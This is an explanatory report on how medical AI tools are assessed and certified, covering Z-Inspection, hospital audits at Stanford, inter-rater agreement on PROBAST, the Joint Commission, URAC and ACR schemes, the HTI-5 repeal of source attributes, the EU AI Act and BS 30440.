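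A questionnaire is better at making people consider subjects that nobody in the room knows much about. Vetter and colleagues admit that their teams lacked specialists in human behaviour and user interface design. That gap was important in Copenhagen, where the software could detect cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, but its alerts did not clearly change what the dispatchers concluded. In an earlier analysis of 108,607 calls, the software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. It also found more of them, but raised more false alarms. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who did not. The emergency service had already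 put the software into use when the trial's results came out.

The WHO and ITU questionnaire took a developer two hours at most, while Z-Inspection requires a team of experts. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20, and one case involved more than 40. These experts are unpaid volunteers, and the teams could not find enough people qualified to review a tool's code or test its security.

*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) prefers Z-Inspection to "formal tick box compliance" and says that it has led to better alignment with ethical principles and more trust among stakeholders. For this claim it cites a work by Zicari and colleagues, who developed the method. None of the projects described here had one team assess a tool with a questionnaire and a separate team assess the same tool with Z-Inspection, so the comparison rests on different tools. The method may be most useful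 before a design is final, when changes are easy to make. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes its use at that stage, for a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data.

### The workload of a hospital review

*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care in California reviews machine learning tools under a programme called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable models". Reviewers look for ethical conflicts, simulate how many patients would benefit, estimate the costs, check whether the hospital's computer systems can support the tool, and plan how to monitor it. Two of the first six tools they assessed moved on to planning and implementation.

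*Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Stanford audit that took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. The audit checked two models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that identify patients who may be near the end of life so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need almost 2,900 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. It would also have to repeat the checks as patients and software change.

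The audit found differences that a questionnaire could not have revealed. On general wards, the Epic model identified 20% of the relevant patients and the Stanford model 69%, although the Stanford model flagged over three times as many patients. Both models missed more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose race the records listed as "Other". The auditors checked the models against doctors' answers about whether a patient's death within a certain period would surprise them, rather than against actual deaths, so the results partly measure how well the models match doctors' expectations. The most common obstacles to routine audits of this kind were poor demographic data and lack of access to data.

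### Whether assessors agree

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when assessors agree on most cases, if nearly all the answers are the same.

Suppose two people assess 100 studies. Each rates 95 as having a high risk of bias and five as having a low risk, but they both give a low rating to only one study. They agree on 92 studies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16. This is because two people who rated 95% of studies as high risk at random would agree on about 90 of them. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the same answers. The difference matters for PROBAST, the 2019 predecessor of PROBAST+AI, because its users rate most studies as having a high risk of bias.

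Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, tested PROBAST with six assessors and 42 studies of models that predict skin cancer. For the first 20 studies, the assessors had only the published instructions, and their agreement (AC1) ranged from 0.07 to 0.54, depending on the part of the instrument. They assessed the other 22 after training with rules written for this type of study, and AC1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. Agreement on the overall verdict improved the most, by about 0.41.

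The training probably helped, although the second batch of studies may also have been easier to judge. Agreement after training does not show that the assessors were right.

Agreement was also poor for the radiomics quality score, a list of items for judging studies that extract numerical features from medical images. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* (Akinci D'Antonoli et al., 2023), groups of assessors scored 33 papers. Their agreement on the total score was 0.30 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Kappa for individual items ranged from −0.12, which is worse than chance, to 0.75. But experienced assessors who scored papers again a month later gave almost the same totals, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.99. This suggests that experienced assessors each apply stable rules, but that these rules differ between assessors.

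The items that cause problems tend to require assessors to make their own judgement, as happened with the core principles of the South Korean guideline and with the chatbot conversations that lacked information about the patient.

Experts using Z-Inspection also disagree about which EU requirements their findings fall under. In the COVID-19 case, more than 40 experts identified over 50 problems, and different groups assigned similar problems to very different requirements. The team had to use language software to find the overlaps before people could agree on a final list. Vetter and colleagues regard the variety of views as a strength, which is reasonable if the aim is to find problems. But counting "transparency problems" is not a sound way to compare two tools, because another team might have filed the same problems under safety.

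### Whether better ratings predict better tools

At least one large study has tested whether a checklist rating predicts how a model performs. Venema and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment tool (PROBAST) using a short form*, rated 556 published medical prediction models with six items from PROBAST. They then looked at how well the models ranked patients in 1,147 tests on new data.

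| Rating | Models | Median change in discrimination on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 20 | −0.9% |
| High risk of bias | 527 | −11.7% |

The other nine models were unclear. The percentages refer to the part of the AUROC above 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.797 with the first change and 0.765 with the second.

Models with a better rating kept more of their original performance, which is good evidence that the items measure something real. But only 20 models had the better rating, and the teams behind them may also have had more data or experience. The rating also does little to help choose among the other 527 models. A model can also rank new patients as well as it ranked the original ones and still not help any of them.

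There seems to be no equivalent study of ALTAI, FUTURE-AI or the CHAI checklists, or of whether tools that meet more criteria harm fewer patients. To test the link with harm, researchers would have to rate many tools before hospitals start using them, then compare missed diagnoses, needless treatment and deaths in hospitals with highly rated and poorly rated tools. They would also have to account for differences between hospitals, because well-run ones may choose better-rated tools and use them more carefully.

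### Remedies for self-assessment, missing information and box-ticking

A tool's owners know the most about it, but they have reasons to describe it favourably. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to dominate the account of how people would use a system, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. They therefore have owners make precise claims and provide evidence for each one. They also exclude outside vendors from the team and keep the owners' information separate from the experts' own observations. The process still depends on good faith, because an owner can withhold bad results or ignore the recommendations.

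Vendors often leave out information that assessors need. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with the items that 15 reporting guidelines recommend. The documents contained a median of 39% of the applicable items. An assessor with only these documents will have to leave many items blank or guess.

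Access to results can partly make up for secrecy about the software. In Copenhagen, the company's model was proprietary, so the experts could not rebuild or test it themselves. The researchers who ran the trial gave them an anonymised summary of the calls, with the times at which the dispatcher and the software recognised a cardiac arrest and whether the patient really had one. With this summary, the experts could reproduce the trial's findings but could not explain why the software failed on some calls.

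Some information is missing because nobody recorded it. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, suggest routinely recording details such as the type of device that produced each image, so that auditors can later check whether a model works on each type. They also point to a checklist that marks the highest-priority items, since professional auditors have limited time and money.

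Box-ticking is hardest to prevent when answering yes takes no effort. One remedy is to replace the question with an experiment. Benbouzid and colleagues proposed a test for the industrial system, which shows engineers a ranked list of settings, to replace the question of whether the developers had considered that users might trust the software too much. Auditors secretly shuffle the list, and if the engineers still pick the top setting, they are relying on the ranking instead of their own judgement. A hospital could try something similar with simulated cases, though not with real patients.

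Hospitals can also do part of the work themselves. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) divides the tasks between developers, who can change a model, and users, who can only change how they use it. For example, a hospital that finds that a program misses hip fractures in patients with metal implants cannot retrain it, but it can send those patients' X-rays straight to a radiologist. Developers and users both list the ways the tool could fail, consider the consequences and decide which failures to deal with first. Liu and colleagues warn that this analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, so they recommend using it to guide critical thinking, not to decide whether a tool is acceptable.

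## Criteria in certification and law

A vague criterion does little harm when a hospital uses it for its own guidance, because staff can discuss what it means. When the same criterion decides whether the hospital is certified or whether a company may sell its product, the answer has to withstand challenges from people with a strong interest in a different answer.

Take the question in the CHAI checklist about whether a designated person can override the tool. A certifier who wanted to base a decision on it would need four things:

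- Fixed wording. Every applicant must face the same question, with "designated" meaning, say, a named role on every shift.
- Defined evidence. The certifier has to decide in advance whether a written policy is enough, or whether someone must watch a nurse dismiss a test alert.
- A trained assessor with no stake in the result. The people who rated melanoma studies for Kaiser and colleagues agreed much more often after training with specific rules.
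- A consequence, such as a refusal, a deadline for correcting the problem or the loss of the certificate.

Making a certificate depend on the answers also changes how applicants behave. A hospital that finds in a private review that nobody can override the alarm at night will probably say so and look for a solution. If the same admission would leave it without a certificate, it has a reason to put a name on the rota without solving the problem.

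### Three American schemes

In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Hospitals it does not accredit can also apply. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas it covers: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. The programme "does not validate or certify individual AI products or tools", according to the Joint Commission's release, as reported by the trade magazine 24x7.

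Two of its executives told Healthcare Dive that a hospital must have a governance structure, a registry of the AI products it uses, a way to track changes to them, continuous monitoring, and training suited to each role. The hospital decides which products need oversight. When asked about AI in the laundry's washing machines, one of the executives, William Walders, thought a hospital could leave them out, but probably not a CT scanner. This freedom is sensible for washing machines but riskier for a sepsis score that came with the record software and that nobody thinks of as AI, because the review may never cover a tool missing from the registry.

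Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certification. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the network says every tool "gets traced like a hospital survey". In its hospital surveys, the Joint Commission follows individual patients through the departments that treat them and questions the staff. Reviewers who traced a sepsis alarm this way could find out that the night nurses never had the training the policy requires, but not how many cases of sepsis the alarm misses.

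A whole network may also be certified after reviewers visit only some of its hospitals. The Joint Commission has a separate certification for the responsible use of health data. If a corporation runs that work centrally but its hospitals do part of it themselves, the Joint Commission certifies the corporation after reviewing a sample of the hospitals. If the AI certification works the same way, patients at hospitals outside the sample will see the same certificate as patients at the reviewed hospitals.

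URAC, another American accreditation organisation, started its programme in September 2025. URAC explains that organisations can apply as a developer of AI, a user or both. Its standards are numbered, like the items in the CHAI checklist. *Dr. Shawn Griffin Presentation* (Griffin, 2026) lists USER 2-1, on testing and monitoring in the user's own setting, and USER 2-2, on verifying that the tool suits the user's patients. For developers, DEV 1-1 covers a plan for managing AI systems and DEV 1-2 a yearly evaluation of that plan. The first three companies to pass were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* reports that Guidehealth passed as both developer and user.

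URAC's developer standards come closest to assessing the product itself. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, companies submit information on training data, testing before release, validation, and how they deal with drift. URAC's assessors therefore judge how a company tests its software rather than testing it themselves. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* says the assessment covers how organisations manage AI in their daily work. Griffin, URAC's president, told Fierce Healthcare that organisations earn accreditation through their behaviour, which is a fair description. The presentation of the accreditation goes further, suggesting that it helps hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools "are safe, ethical and effective", but a hospital can verify that a tool suits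 its patients and train its nurses, and still have an alarm that catches only a third of cases.

The third scheme is for radiology. The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced it on 1 December 2026, and Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme covers imaging AI that the FDA regulates and some that it doesn't.

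ARCH-AI, the forerunner of the American College of Radiology's AI accreditation programme, relied on radiology practices to attest to their own compliance (American College of Radiology, 2024). The college planned to retire the ARCH-AI designation once it had an accreditation programme, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. The new scheme therefore replaces self-attestation with outside assessment. It also builds on a practice parameter, a formal statement of how facilities should work, which the college's council approved at its 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, 2026).

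Acceptance testing means trying the software on the facility's own scans before relying on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* quotes Christoph Wald of the ACR as saying, when ARCH-AI began, that "Even FDA-cleared products must be tested locally". The college also runs a registry that tracks how algorithms perform over time and can reveal changes caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were preparing to join. Such data would give an assessor much better evidence than a monitoring plan.

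| Scheme | Who gets the certificate | How close the criteria come to the tool | What the certificate does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Hospitals and health systems | A registry of tools and monitoring of their performance | That any particular tool is accurate |
| URAC, for users | Hospitals and other providers | Testing on site and a check that the tool suits the patients | That the test results were good |
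| URAC, for developers | Companies | How the company trains, tests and describes its software | That the software works in a given hospital |
| ACR | Radiology facilities | Acceptance testing on local scans, then monitoring | That patients are better off |

There is a good argument for examining organisations. The right threshold for Epic's second sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, so a hospital could not learn from a certificate for the model alone how the model would perform at that site. A hospital that monitors its tools properly would find this out within months. The argument fails if reviewers accept the existence of monitoring as proof that someone acts on the results.

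### The federal rule on decision support and its repeal

For almost two years, American hospitals received information about the tools themselves through a different kind of certification. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so most developers have little choice but to seek it.

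From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance in validation, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language and available to the user on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

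These were document items about a product. They set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing a poor model. But they addressed a gap, because Lu and colleagues had found that Epic's documents typically left out most of what reporting guidelines recommend.

ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. Nonalgorithmic reports that it removes the duties to provide source attributes and to manage risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the removal of the source-attribute duty as eliminating "AI model cards". According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts on 1 January 2027. These two federal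 requirements therefore end around the turn of the year.

ONC "significantly scaled back its approach" between the December 2025 proposal and the final rule, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it kept the cuts to AI information. ONC argues that developers will have more time for what their customers need and that lower barriers will bring more competition. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the rule. The rule is expected to save $1.5 billion, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. That figure covers the whole rule, so we cannot tell from it what the source attributes cost.

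Developers can still publish the same information, and hospitals can still demand it in a contract, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power with its record supplier than a large university hospital does. Hospitals also keep duties that the information helped them meet. One source attribute was whether a tool used particular demographic data, and ONC had advised that source attributes could help clinicians comply with the federal rule against discrimination through decision-support tools. HTI-5 doesn't change that rule, so hospitals must still look for discrimination, but with less right to know what is in the software.

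### From the AI Act to a file of evidence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a medical AI tool as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes require outside assessment. A sepsis alarm would therefore normally fall under both laws.

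Human oversight is a useful example of a requirement that starts as a broad principle and becomes something an assessor can read or try out.

1. The law. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. This is already more specific than "respect human autonomy", but the article has no test for "effectively".
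2. The standard. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the Act. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. When the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements which the standard covers, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Manufacturers may also prove compliance in another way, though they then have to defend their own method.
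3. The evidence. The manufacturer puts its oversight measures in the technical file. For the sepsis alarm, the file might contain the design of the dismiss button, the instructions on when to distrust an alert, and a trial in which nurses handled both true and false alarms.
4. The decision. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, examines the file and the manufacturer's quality system. Without its certificate, the manufacturer cannot put the CE mark on the alarm or sell it in the EU.

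The evidence chosen in the third step determines how much of the principle the standard preserves. A dismiss button is easy to verify, but Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment showed that freedom to reject advice does not guarantee good decisions. If the standard required only the button, the manufacturer could satisfy the presumption with very weak evidence of effective oversight. Requiring a trial that includes wrong alerts would preserve more of the principle, but compliance would be more expensive.

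The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, and the manufacturer can keep a single technical file for both laws. Many of the requirements overlap, since device law already requires a clinical evaluation and risk management, usually according to ISO 14971. The AI Act adds more explicit duties, such as those on logging and data governance. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and developers must examine them for bias. The Act also allows developers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they cannot detect bias without it. That could help projects like AI-PROGNOSIS, which lacked such data.

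A CE mark doesn't cover how a hospital uses the alarm. The EU AI Act separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the notified body that approved the alarm doesn't assess those people. An American-style certificate for the organisation would fill part of this gap.

The dates have moved because the standards are late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. As passed, the Act applied the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. During 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. In the meantime, medical AI is still regulated under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

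A second proposal, made by the Commission in December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The EU would instead introduce such requirements through device law. Supporters think this would avoid duplicate rules. The risk is that requirements such as effective oversight would depend on later, more technical legislation that few patients or doctors will keep track of.

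### BS 30440, a list made for auditors

The British Standards Institution published BS 30440, a validation framework for healthcare AI, in 2023. It is a specification, a type of standard with requirements that a product or supplier either meets or does not. The supplier collects evidence for each requirement, and an independent auditor can check that evidence.

The requirements follow a product through five phases:

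| Phase | An example of what an auditor might look for with the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Inception | A stated clinical need, and reasons to think that an alarm would meet it |
| Development | Records of where the training data came from and whom they represent |
| Validation | Results on patients whose data the developers did not use |
| Deployment | A plan for fitting the alarm into the nurses' work |
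| Monitoring | A way to notice falling accuracy, and someone responsible for acting on it |

The examples are illustrations, not the standard's wording. Its subjects include clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair outcomes, many of which FUTURE-AI also covers. But FUTURE-AI gives developers recommendations and leaves the technique to them, while BS 30440 is meant to let an outsider determine whether a supplier has complied.

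It is also more directly about the tool than the American certificates are. An auditor who reads the validation results learns something about the alarm, whereas a Joint Commission reviewer mainly learns about the hospital. But good results elsewhere don't show that the alarm suits this hospital's patients, and an auditor has to judge whether the evidence of benefit is good enough.

British law does not require compliance with BS 30440, but a hospital can require it of suppliers when inviting bids. Hospitals then don't each need to write their own questionnaire, though the requirement may exclude a small company that has a good product but cannot afford an audit.

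### Whether criteria should be binding

Voluntary certificates tend to go first to organisations that already follow good practice. According to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, Hackensack Meridian had been refining its AI governance for years before it applied. The certificate may have confirmed good practice there without adding much to it. Safety experts worry most about hospitals that switched on an alarm because it came with the software, and those hospitals have no reason to apply. Only a binding requirement on the hospitals or their suppliers is sure to reach them.

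Writing a criterion into law can make an early mistake hard to correct. If a 2015 law had specified how to identify sepsis when testing an alarm, it would have been out of date in 2016, when the Sepsis-3 definition appeared. The European method reduces this risk by keeping "effective oversight" in the law and the details in standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. Its weakness is delay, because a law that relies on standards is hard to apply until someone has written them.

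In the United States, the source attributes had the opposite problem and did not last long enough to become frozen. Developers had to build the displays for them by January 2025, and the requirement will have lasted about two years. Companies are unlikely to invest much in good documentation if they expect the next administration to drop the rule.

The usual argument for fewer requirements is the burden on small hospitals, and it influenced the Joint Commission. Its staff first considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body. They dropped the idea when they realised that in some places, as Walders told Healthcare Dive, the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. A rule requiring seven specialists would have excluded such a hospital. Under the looser wording, two hospitals can both have "an appropriate governance structure" when one has a committee that tests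 every tool and the other has a manager who signs for them. Reviewers will have to decide for themselves what counts as appropriate, and they may not all set the same threshold.

But the burden depends on who has the duty, and the source attribute requirements applied mostly to software developers. A developer already knows most of the information and has to write it down only once. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer needs 200 hours to document a model well, and each of 100 hospitals would need 20 hours to find the same facts on its own. Legally requiring the developer to document the model then replaces 2,000 hours of work with 200. Removing that requirement saves the developer money and can leave small hospitals with more to do. The developer may pass its costs on to hospitals through higher prices, in which case they would save less than the hours suggest.

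The complaint that certification rewards paperwork is harder to answer. Plans, policies and registries are cheap to inspect, so they fill the lists. A hospital can pay a consultant to write all of them. Performance data are better evidence, but attaching a penalty to bad results discourages people from looking for them. A certifier could instead reward hospitals for finding problems:

> Show the monitoring results for three tools that the assessor picks from the registry. For each problem the results revealed in the past year, what did the hospital change, and did the change work?

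A hospital cannot answer this question well with a policy alone, and finding a fault does not count against it. A small hospital could answer it for its three most important tools. It would still need a supplier willing to provide the data, which is one reason to make disclosure mandatory even where everything else stays voluntary.

No one yet knows how much these criteria help patients. The Joint Commission issued its first AI certificate about four months ago and the ACR's pilots have not begun, so it is too early to compare missed diagnoses or deaths in certified and uncertified hospitals. Later comparisons will also have to account for self-selection, because the certified hospitals volunteered. Certifiers could make these comparisons easier by recording, from the start, how each applicant's tools performed before and after the review.
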